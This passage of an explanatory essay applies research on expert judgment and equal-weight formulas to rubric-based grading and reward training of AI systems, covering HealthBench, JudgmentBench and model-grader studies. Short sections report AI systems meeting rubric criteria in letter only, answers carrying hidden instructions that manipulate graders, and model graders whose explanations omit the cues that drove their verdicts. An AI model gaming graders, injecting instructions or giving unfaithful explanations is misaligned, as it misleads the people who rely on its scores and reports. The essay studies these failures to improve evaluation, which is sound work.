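The formulas' advantage is somewhat uncertain because many had weights fitted to the same people whose outcomes they predicted, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. The figures above include a correction for this. With a stricter correction, meant to estimate how the same weights would do with new applicants, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

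A developer who has no reliable measure of quality can't fit weights, so the most relevant samples are the eight in which the formula gave every cue equal weight. The formula did better than the judges in all eight, with an average correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.23. Some of these samples involved the same people, so they aren't eight independent tests, but the result can't be due to fitted weights.

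Judgment predicted better than the formula in one of the 25 samples. Faculty ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with the students' later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. With so few students, much of that gap could be due to chance.

Many of the cues in these studies were test scores, which nobody had to judge from a text. *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) is closer to the situation of someone rating AI answers. It used a large database of structured interviews, in which the cues were ratings of the interviewers' own impressions. Combining these ratings by formula predicted the outcome better than the overall judgment did. Using both was the most accurate, so the overall judgment must have contained information that the separate ratings missed.

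All of these studies compare two ways of using information the judges already had. A developer may instead have to choose between cue ratings from laypeople and verdicts from physicians. These results can't settle that choice, which depends on how well laypeople read the cues.

### Why crude weights work so well

A formula with equal weights can beat an expert, even though the cues surely don't all matter equally. Dawes found the reason partly by accident. He had believed that models of judges beat the judges because they apply the judges' valid principles consistently, but he withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks, using random weights but making each cue count in the right direction. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the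 models of the judges, and equal weights did better still.

| What was predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, from ten measures | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, from three measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

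The 0.19 in the last row is the least reliable of the judges' figures, because the admissions committee had rated only 23 of the 111 students on a comparable scale. Few of the individual judges behind the averages beat equal weights. Only five of the 29 clinicians who judged the psychiatric patients did, and none of the 80 students who predicted grades at the University of Illinois did.

The size of the weights matters so little because formulas that use the same cues give similar totals. Suppose one physician counts dose twice as much as contraindications and another does the reverse. Their totals still correlate at 0.80 if the two cues are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5. Getting a cue's direction wrong matters far more. If the cues are uncorrelated and a third physician gives them weights of the same size but counts contraindications as a bad sign, that physician's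 totals won't correlate at all with totals that weight the cues equally and count both as good signs.

Adding cues together also helps in itself. If k cues each correlate at v with quality and at r with one another, their equally weighted sum correlates with quality at

k·v / √(k + k(k − 1)·r)

If four cues each correlate at only 0.3 with quality, their sum correlates with quality at 0.60 when the cues are uncorrelated with one another. That falls to 0.38 when the cues correlate with one another at 0.5, because each cue then adds less new information. The benefit of combining predictors also explains why equal weights beat random weights on average. Averaging all the random formulas gives the equal-weight formula, and an average of several valid predictors is more accurate than a typical one of them alone.

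Fitted weights have the opposite problem, because regression also fits accidents of the sample. Dawes reports that they need about 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. A developer with 12 cues would therefore need around 200 answers whose quality someone had established independently. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) analysed the question mathematically, and the exact number depends partly on how predictable the outcome is and how the cues correlate. Wainer, drawing on their work, concluded that equal weights are not much worse than fitted ones and are frequently better. He thought this reflected the weaknesses of regression more than human incompetence.

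However, equal weights fell well short of fitted weights for the psychiatric patients, with 861 cases and 11 scores. They also do badly when one cue matters much more than the others. If the true weights in the drug case were 0.8 for dose and 0.1 for contraindications, the best possible formula would reach 0.81, but equal weights would reach only 0.64.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan summed up their advice as "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

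#### Who chooses and who rates

Equal weights can also get people past a disagreement about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping someone from shooting back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

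Hammond and Adelman, whose 1976 account Dawes retells, asked the policymakers and the ballistics experts separate questions. The policymakers named three goals for a bullet: stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury and not harming bystanders. The experts then rated the available bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the old bullet and was less likely to injure people than either the old bullet or the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

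Here, people who weren't ballistics experts chose the cues and experts rated them, the reverse of the drug case. That made sense because choosing what a bullet should achieve is a matter of policy, but judging what it does to a body takes technical knowledge. A physician knows better than a layperson what makes advice about a drug safe, but readers may know better whether they can follow it.

In the Denver case, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving those two and stopping power equal weight came close to counting injury twice. The same problem applies to checklists. A checklist for judging AI answers that has one item on dose and five on aspects of friendliness in effect gives friendliness more weight.

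### A checklist for the drug case

The running example shows how well cue readings have to work. Quality still depends on dose with a weight of 0.7 and on contraindications with a weight of 0.5. The physician names these two cues, and a formula adds them with equal weights. The cues are uncorrelated, so their sum has a standard deviation of √2. If someone reads both perfectly, the total correlates with quality at

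(0.7 + 0.5) / √2 = 0.85

which is almost the 0.86 that the best possible weights would achieve. When every reading correlates with the truth at less than 1, and the errors are independent, achievement falls in proportion. Readings that correlate at 0.7 with the truth give 0.85 × 0.7, or 0.59.

| How the answers are scored | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Layperson's overall verdict | 0.19 |
| Physician's overall verdict | 0.67 |
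| Dose and contraindication, read perfectly | 0.85 |
| Dose and contraindication, readings correlate at 0.7 with the truth | 0.59 |
| The same, using the average of ten people's readings | 0.81 |
| Dose, contraindication and length, read perfectly | 0.69 |

For the formula to match one physician's verdict, laypeople's readings would have to correlate with the truth at about 0.79 (0.67 / 0.85). That is difficult but possible for a dose that a rater can look up in a table. A correlation of only about 0.22 would be enough to match the laypeople's own verdict. So even quite poor cue ratings can be better than asking laypeople which answer they prefer, provided that the errors are independent.

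Cue readings also benefit more from averaging than overall verdicts do. Averaging ten laypeople's cue readings gives 0.81, compared with 0.25 for ten of their overall verdicts and 0.83 for ten physicians' verdicts. The 0.81 figure assumes that each layperson misreads different answers, but they may all overlook the same missing warning.

#### One cue too many

In the last row of the table, the physician mistakenly adds length to the list. Length has no relation to quality in this example but gets a third of the weight, so achievement falls from 0.85 to 0.69 even though every reading is perfect. If longer answers were somewhat worse, with a true weight of −0.3, achievement would fall to 0.52.

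In 1972 Dawes planned to study how weak a cue has to be before adding it at equal weight does harm. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other, a new one helps only if its correlation with quality is above a threshold, which is slightly below half the average correlation for the cues already on the list. Dose and contraindication have an average correlation of 0.6 with quality, so a third cue would need a correlation of at least 0.27, or more if it overlapped with those two.

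Experts may list cues that hardly matter, as Slovic's stockbroker perhaps did, so someone who plans to weight the cues equally should ask for a short list. Another option is to ask the experts for weights too, though people's stated weights are often unreliable.

### When an overall verdict is better

#### Something is missing from the list

Suppose an answer gives the right dose and contraindications for ibuprofen, then suggests adding naproxen if the pain continues. Taking the two together raises the risk of stomach bleeding because they are similar drugs. A physician reading the whole answer would probably object, but a formula that counts only dose and contraindications would give it the top score.

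In the lens model equation, the physician's achievement of 0.67 assumes that C is zero, meaning that the physician notices nothing relevant beyond the listed cues. With a C of 0.17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, achievement would rise to 0.72. To beat perfect readings of the two cues, the physician would need a C of about 0.57, which would be extraordinary. But if laypeople's readings correlate at only 0.7 with the truth, the physician's verdict is more accurate even when C is zero.

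People judging applicants seem to overestimate the value of information that a formula leaves out. The judges whom Kuncel and colleagues studied often had such information, but on average they still predicted less well than the formula. AI answers may differ, because a single sentence that no listed cue covers can make medical advice dangerous, while an applicant's unlisted qualities are usually minor compared with test scores and interviews.

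#### Cues that depend on each other

An answer about ibuprofen may be safe only if the dose is right *and* the contraindications are listed. Adding the two cues ignores this requirement, but if each condition is met in half of all answers, independently of the other, the sum still correlates at 0.82 with whether the answer is safe. Dawes and Rorer found in computer simulations that weighted sums closely approximate many rules of this kind, provided that more of a cue is never a bad sign, whatever the other cues are. Errors in reading the cues also blur sharp thresholds, which makes the best rule more like a simple sum.

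Some cues don't meet that condition. Telling someone to go to hospital immediately is good advice if they have black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, but bad advice if they only have a sore back. If half the questions describe an emergency and half the answers to each kind of question recommend going to hospital, this advice has no correlation with quality, and a formula that rewards it will only add noise. The physician could rename the cue "urgency that fits the symptoms", but then the rater has to know which symptoms are urgent. The rater would again be combining cues mentally, much as forecasters did when they had to decide whether the core of a storm was descending.

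A sum also lets minor strengths make up for a serious fault. On a list of ten equally weighted items, an answer that recommends an overdose but is otherwise perfect scores nine, while a safe answer with two small failings scores eight. The formula could instead reject every answer with a dangerous dose and add up points only for the rest, which would be just as mechanical.

In 1978, Remus and Jenicke raised the related objection that the correlations in Dawes's evidence don't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best of several options, so a good ranking is what matters. This is a reasonable defence when a rater compares two AI answers, although a formula that usually ranks answers well may still fail on the rare pair where one answer is dangerous. It is a weaker defence when someone has to decide whether an answer is safe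 enough to show anyone.

#### Ratings that are not really separate

The calculation above also assumed that a rater's errors on one cue are unrelated to their errors on the others. But people often form a general impression and let it influence every rating, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. The crowd workers who gave summaries nearly the same marks for four different qualities may have been doing this.

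Suppose a layperson's readings of dose and contraindication each correlate at 0.7 with the truth, as before, but all of the error in both comes from being impressed by length. The two errors then no longer partly cancel when the formula adds the readings, so achievement falls from 0.59 to 0.48, which is still well above the 0.19 for the layperson's verdict. But the total now correlates at 0.82 with length, compared with 0.70 for the verdict. Training a system on these scores would strongly reward longer answers, even though the formula doesn't include length and nobody was asked about it.

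Rating each cue separately on a form therefore doesn't guarantee that the judgments are independent. Giving each cue to a different rater would stop one person's impression from affecting the whole score, but it wouldn't help if every rater is impressed by length. A rater could instead see only the sentence that gives the dose, so that the length and tone of the rest of the answer can't influence the rating. This wouldn't work for a missing contraindication, because a rater has to read the whole answer to confirm that it's missing.

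Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend a compromise for business decisions such as acquisitions. A team decides in advance which aspects to assess, assesses each one as independently as possible, and discusses the decision only after finishing all the assessments. The final step is still a judgment, so people can consider factors that weren't on the list. The delay is meant to keep an early overall opinion from shaping the separate assessments. For the same reason, a developer who wants both cue ratings and a verdict from the same person should probably ask for the verdict last.

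#### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The case for separate cue ratings depends on experts being able to name the cues. Dawes himself cited chess masters as people who excel at seeing what matters on a board, and that skill is hard to turn into a list. A physician may likewise feel that an answer is wrong before being able to say why. Lists can even hinder experts, as they did the dermatologists diagnosing skin conditions.

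If the expert can't supply a formula, a researcher can sometimes fit one to the expert's verdicts. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, showed that replacing judges with models of themselves should improve predictions slightly under almost any realistic conditions, including where nobody knows the right answers. In the drug case, a model of the physician would reach 0.85, the same as equal weights. But somebody still has to measure the cues the model uses, so fitting a model helps experts who can't state their weights more than those who can't identify their cues.

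How the cues are put into numbers also matters. In a 1976 study by Libby that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios of their own choosing to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of their judgments 72%, apparently a rare case of people outperforming the models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes pointed out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, but the outcomes were already known by then, which makes it easier to find a ratio that performs well.

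#### Using both

A developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between separate cue ratings and an overall judgment. In the interview study by Ganzach and colleagues, combining the formula with the overall judgment was most accurate. In the drug case, whether combining them helps depends on who gives the overall verdict. A formula applied to laypeople's cue readings reaches an achievement of 0.59, and a physician's verdict reaches 0.67. If their errors are independent, averaging the two reaches 0.72, because the physician weights the same valid cues but makes mistakes on different answers. Averaging the formula with a layperson's verdict instead lowers achievement from 0.59 to 0.52, because that verdict mostly adds a preference for length.

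## How expert criteria are used to train and grade AI systems

AI developers already combine cue ratings by formula. Experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A person or a *model grader* (a language model that scores other models' outputs) decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the points. Developers use the total to compare models or as the reward when training one.

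### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so questions with long rubrics don't count for more than questions with short ones.

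One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard calculation (40 × 65 × 0.3) puts his full deficit at 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

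The table applies the rubric for this question to two invented answers. The long answer explains the calculation carefully and recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. The short answer recommends 150 mEq and warns against correcting too fast.

| Criterion | Weight | Long, unsafe answer | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the deficit with the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
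| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Score | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The long, unsafe answer scores higher, even though the rubric gives the correct dose the highest weight. This result depends on a lenient grader. The full wording of the criteria on steps and severity also requires caution, so a strict grader could fail the answer on both, which would lower its score to 0.32. The formula would need a separate rule that fails any answer with an unsafe dose.

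GPT-4o, rather than a physician, wrote this rubric from the reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues chose a number for each label by hand.

### HealthBench

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of how well models handle 5,000 medical conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties produced 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten for each conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for doing something harmful. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

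HealthBench checks its model grader by comparing the grader's decisions with physicians' decisions about the same criteria. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading when most criteria go unmet. Suppose physicians decide that some answers meet 20 of 100 criteria. A grader that marks everything "not met" will agree with them 80% of the time without reading a word. HealthBench therefore uses a measure called macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) also adopts. For each of the two verdicts, one calculates

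F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

and then averages the two results. The lazy grader gets 0.89 for "not met" and 0 for "met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Physicians disagree with one another, which makes it harder to say how high a grader's agreement with them should be. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had judgments from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements are one against one and nobody can tell which physician was the outlier. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary lapses.

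Another medical benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), uses physicians' agreement with one another as the standard for its grader. Three senior physicians independently assessed 159 answers, and the researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth to settle disagreements. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its margin of error includes their average. It can therefore pass even if it agrees less well than a typical physician does.

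All of these checks test how well a grader reads the cues, not whether the criteria are relevant or the points are about right.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using rubric scores as the reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against a rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Both models are now old. In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

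| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat overall impressions. But a reference answer alone produced a 7.8-point improvement, about two-thirds of the largest gain in the table. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the grader what a good answer contains, and less from dividing the judgment into parts.

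HealthBench also favoured rubric training somewhat, because it is scored with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. A model could gain points by learning what that grader rewards. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics beat training on overall impressions by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench in their main experiments. The multiple-choice result is better evidence that the models had really improved.

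Having the grader read the rubric and then give the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10 worked better overall than using a formula to add up the weights. This is surprising, because formulas often beat judges in studies of job applicants. The hand-picked weights may have been poor, or the overall rating may have reflected problems that the rubric omitted. A grader that gives an overall rating can also treat an unsafe dose as disqualifying. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

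The importance labels didn't seem to help either. Models trained with all the criteria and their labels scored 37.2%, and models trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Settings that appeared similar gave 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, so differences of a point or two mean little. Dawes would have expected weights to matter less than the choice of criteria. But a model assigned these labels, so the experiment doesn't test the points that physicians assign.

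### Rubrics against overall preferences

The most direct comparison of rubrics with overall preferences comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. For some tasks, a lawyer scored three pieces of work against a rubric written by legal experts, and for others, the lawyer chose the better piece from each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each piece under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate, and the researchers tested which method recovered that order.

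| | Rubric scores | Overall preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the better work | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row makes the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer. Each pair of quality levels on each task had about 17 preferences. If each preference is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. With a method that is right 54% of the time, the majority would be right about 64% of the time.

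Length explains much of the remaining gap. The better work was usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse work to reverse which piece was longer and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance. Without it, overall preferences would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics. This adjustment may be too large, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer. Even so, lawyers' preferences evidently depend heavily on length, which a layperson could also see.

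The intended order is also a weak criterion, because nobody established that the "excellent" work was legally better. Its instructions asked for more depth, precision and nuance all at once. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, perhaps because even the intermediate work usually covered the points on the list. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at detecting these differences. It also cites a study of American law exams in which a model that was given the rubric and compared answers in pairs did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

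All the raters in *JudgmentBench* were lawyers, so the results can't show whether an expert's rubric would help a layperson more than it helped the lawyers. Yang and colleagues also didn't train any models, but they cite earlier work in which models trained on checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models.

### Testing the criteria themselves

In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric's criteria against a real outcome. They studied a Chinese matchmaking service whose staff sell subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 sales conversations on seven qualities, and company records showed which 25 had led to a payment.

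| Quality | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Judging when to press on and when to pause | 0.35 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| All seven qualities, weighted equally | 0.27 |

The overall score predicted payment less well than either of the two best criteria did alone, because it weighted weak and strong criteria equally. New weights raised the correlation to 0.35, but the researchers chose them using the same 60 conversations. With so few conversations, the near-zero result for memory is also compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.27. Payment shows that a conversation led to a sale, which may matter more to the company than to the parent. A developer who dropped memory from the rubric because it didn't predict payment would be judging conversations by the company's goal.

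Whether people or models write the criteria can matter a great deal. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to include format and length but leave out safety limits and whether a task was feasible. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', but those models had a reference answer to work from, which supplied much of what an expert would have added.

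The survey also reports that, as training proceeds, the weights people assign to criteria correspond less closely to how informative the criteria are. The weights may still be right. For example, once every answer gives a safe dose, the dose criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, but removing it could let unsafe doses return.

### Asking people about features

Someone has to write a rubric before anyone rates an answer with it. Another approach is to ask raters about features while they compare examples. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with pictures of mushrooms that varied in six features, including colour and smell. People chose the better mushroom, said which was better on each feature, and described which features mattered.

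The reward model learns from both kinds of choice. Training minimises

total error = (1 − β) × error on whole mushrooms + β × error on single features

where β sets how much the answers about single features count. Peng and colleagues used 0.5. They also assumed that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, which let them create extra training examples. Suppose a physician prefers the short, safe ibuprofen answer to the long, unsafe one and says that only the dose mattered. The method creates a second pair in which the safe answer is long and the unsafe one short, and keeps the same preference. With both pairs in the data, length no longer predicts the choice.

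In simulations, this method learned an accurate reward model from fewer comparisons than ordinary preferences required, especially when only one of the six features mattered. An experiment with 36 people gave similar results. People who answered every kind of question did not take significantly longer than those who only chose mushrooms. Oddly, people who compared features without describing them did take longer, but each group had only 12 people.

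The participants had a large advantage over a typical rater of AI answers because the researchers had told them how much each feature was worth. The method could do harm with raters who don't know this. A layperson who prefers the long, unsafe answer might say that the clear explanation mattered. The method would then treat the dose as irrelevant and create a pair with the doses swapped and the preference unchanged. The reward model would learn to ignore the dose faster than it would from the original choice. Peng and colleagues also note that swapping features is harder in text than in pictures.

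#### Non-experts teaching a robot

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, separated features from weights more completely. In one example, a robot arm had to learn to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. A person first taught it the feature, distance from the laptop, by repeatedly moving the arm from directly above the laptop to a safe distance in different directions. The robot then learned how much that feature should count.

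Twelve people who were new to the method each taught a simulated arm three features: height above a table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. On average, their features were less accurate than those of the expert researchers, but much closer in accuracy to those than to random guesses. The difference between novices and experts wasn't statistically significant, although with 12 novices a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

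When the robot lacked only one feature and novices taught it that feature, it learned a more accurate reward than a standard method that learned everything at once from experts' demonstrations. When novices taught all the features, this advantage disappeared, presumably because the errors in several features added up. The researchers suspect that the awkward, mouse-operated simulator was partly responsible.

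This setup is close to having laypeople rate cues that an expert has chosen. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, and experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. Nobody tested whether the novices would have thought of distance from the laptop as a feature themselves. Most of the novices also had technical backgrounds. Distance from a laptop is also much easier to judge than whether a drug warning is adequate.

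More recent methods look for features during training. Chen, Han and colleagues describe one in which a model compares answers from the system being trained with those from a reference system and writes new criteria for the differences. This can catch problems that no expert foresaw, but it means that a model decides which differences matter.

### How rubrics fail

#### Criteria met in letter only

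If a rubric gives points for mentioning stomach ulcers, an AI system can earn those points by adding ulcers to a list of forty warnings that patients are unlikely to read. Training makes this more likely because it rewards any wording that satisfies the grader, whether or not it helps the reader. Some developers add criteria that deduct points for such tricks, but they can do this only for tricks someone has already noticed.

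A rubric's author can sometimes catch such weaknesses earlier. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports that a measure of criteria's validity fell sharply when researchers rewrote the criteria to make them easy to game. The measure fell further for criteria about written work than for technical checklists, perhaps because prose leaves more room for interpretation.

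Answers can also contain hidden instructions to the grader. *SoK* cites a study in which such instructions manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average. A physician grading with a checklist would presumably ignore an instruction to give full marks.

#### Missing criteria

A rubric doesn't penalize a mistake its author didn't anticipate, such as advice to take a second, similar painkiller. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers had one model insert errors into another's answers to HealthBench questions and then graded the results. They concluded that medical rubrics have blind spots for invented facts. False statements can be about anything, so no list of required points can cover them all. Telling the grader to look for errors in general might help, but the grader would then need its own medical knowledge.

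Chen, Han and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible standard of quality is uncorrelated with the list, though that standard may be one that nobody holds. The more practical problem is that a list written for every question misses what matters in a particular one. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse in training than criteria written for each question.

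A rubric whose criteria most answers meet may separate bad answers from acceptable ones but give a good answer and an excellent one the same score. According to the survey, this is especially harmful late in training, when most answers already score highly and small grading errors determine which of them the system learns from.

#### Authors who disagree

Two physicians writing a rubric for the same question will probably write different ones. Like the audit managers who agreed on few signs of fraud, they may disagree about what an answer has to mention. Even if all their criteria are sensible, two rubrics that each have eight equally weighted criteria and share only four will give total scores that correlate at just 0.5, assuming the criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable.

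HealthBench partly addresses this with 34 criteria that several physicians validated, covering critical behaviour such as directing people to hospital in an emergency. These criteria apply to 3,671 of the conversations. Requiring agreement among physicians makes a criterion less likely to be one physician's personal preference, but it also favours criteria that apply to many conversations over criteria about the specific facts that make one answer dangerous.

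### Cues that model graders don't mention

Model graders usually explain their verdicts. If these explanations were accurate, they would be a convenient way to check which cues the graders use. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether the explanations are accurate in *The Silent Judge*. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with made-up labels for who wrote each text or when. Then they swapped the labels without changing the texts.

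GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Labelling an answer as expert-written rather than from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 percentage points. Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

A larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models. The table shows how much swapping the dates changed some models' choices and how often their explanations mentioned the dates.

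| Model and material | Change in choices | Explanations that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B, factual answers | 37 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |

In Qwen's results for factual answers, the date influenced the verdict even when the model mentioned it. A model that mentioned dates for one kind of text did not reliably mention them for another.

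A date or an author's expertise can be relevant to a grader's verdict. An answer from 1950 about treating an infection is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown author. The date has much less bearing on whether a story is good. In either case, a developer who read only the graders' explanations would not have discovered the influence of these cues. The models tested are old and gave overall verdicts. Neither study tested whether graders are less susceptible when they check one criterion at a time.

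#### The lens model applied to language models

Researchers can estimate a model's cue weights from its decisions, as psychologists do with people, instead of relying on explanations. Weller and Barkett (2026) did this in *Whose Alignment?*, using 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. They coded 45 cues for each case, such as delays and access to a lawyer, and had ten language models decide the same cases. Then they compared each model's weights with those estimated from the court's decisions.

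Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which equals the lens model's G when the cues are uncorrelated and standardised. The cosine ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and a model's general test results and price did not predict it. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often.

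Some of the worst-performing models improved greatly when they were told whether each cue was a strong, moderate or weak indicator for the court. GPT-5.4-nano's value rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. Showing models how their own weights differed from the court's was less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 about as much, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's value by 0.35. Stating expert weights may be a useful way to instruct a model grader, though someone should measure whether this changes its decisions.

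The same instructions helped little with consumer credit decisions. Five models started with values between −0.25 and 0.06, and none exceeded 0.21 after the researchers told them a German bank's weights. The models' decisions were easy to predict from the cues, so the models were consistently applying rules that differed from the bank's. The bank's past ratings also gave weight to sex and to being a foreign worker, so copying them closely could have meant copying discrimination. The models did not readily adopt those two weights.

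Researchers have to infer a person's cue use from behaviour, but they can also look inside a language model. *Represented but misread* adds a second lens to Brunswik's lens model. In the first lens, the language model encodes the cues in a text as internal activity, and in the second it turns that activity into an answer. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity can show whether the information is there.

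Classifiers could tell true from false statements containing a negation almost perfectly in every model tested, but several models answered poorly until post-training corrected this. The models also encoded whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, but post-training made their answers on this task less accurate on average. A grader's mistake may therefore come from failing to use a cue it has encoded, and more information about the cue might not help.

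Correcting the second lens with examples can also make judgments worse on other kinds of text. Training models on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved their judgments of newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it pushed their answers in the wrong direction. A developer who calibrates a grader on one kind of answer should test it again on others.

### Judging research proposals

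Some judgments are difficult for both experts and models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

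With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. The sample is also too small to conclude safely that newer models have become worse. But these models can prove famous theorems, so general ability evidently doesn't ensure that a model weighs the features of a proposal as experts do.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities. In blinded reviews, experts found that the AI proposals fell short of recent papers most in their chances of success and least in presentation. A grader that relies on presentation would have trouble judging such proposals, because the most visible cue would reveal little about whether the research will work.

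A rubric might help if experts can name the less visible cues. Its items could include whether an experiment could produce evidence against the proposal's main idea, or whether a simpler explanation would predict the same result. A model grader would still have to judge each item, which may take nearly as much expertise as judging the whole proposal. There is also no criterion yet that is independent of expert opinion. The labels in *TASTE* are expert opinions, and it could take years to learn which of the proposals would have led to useful research.
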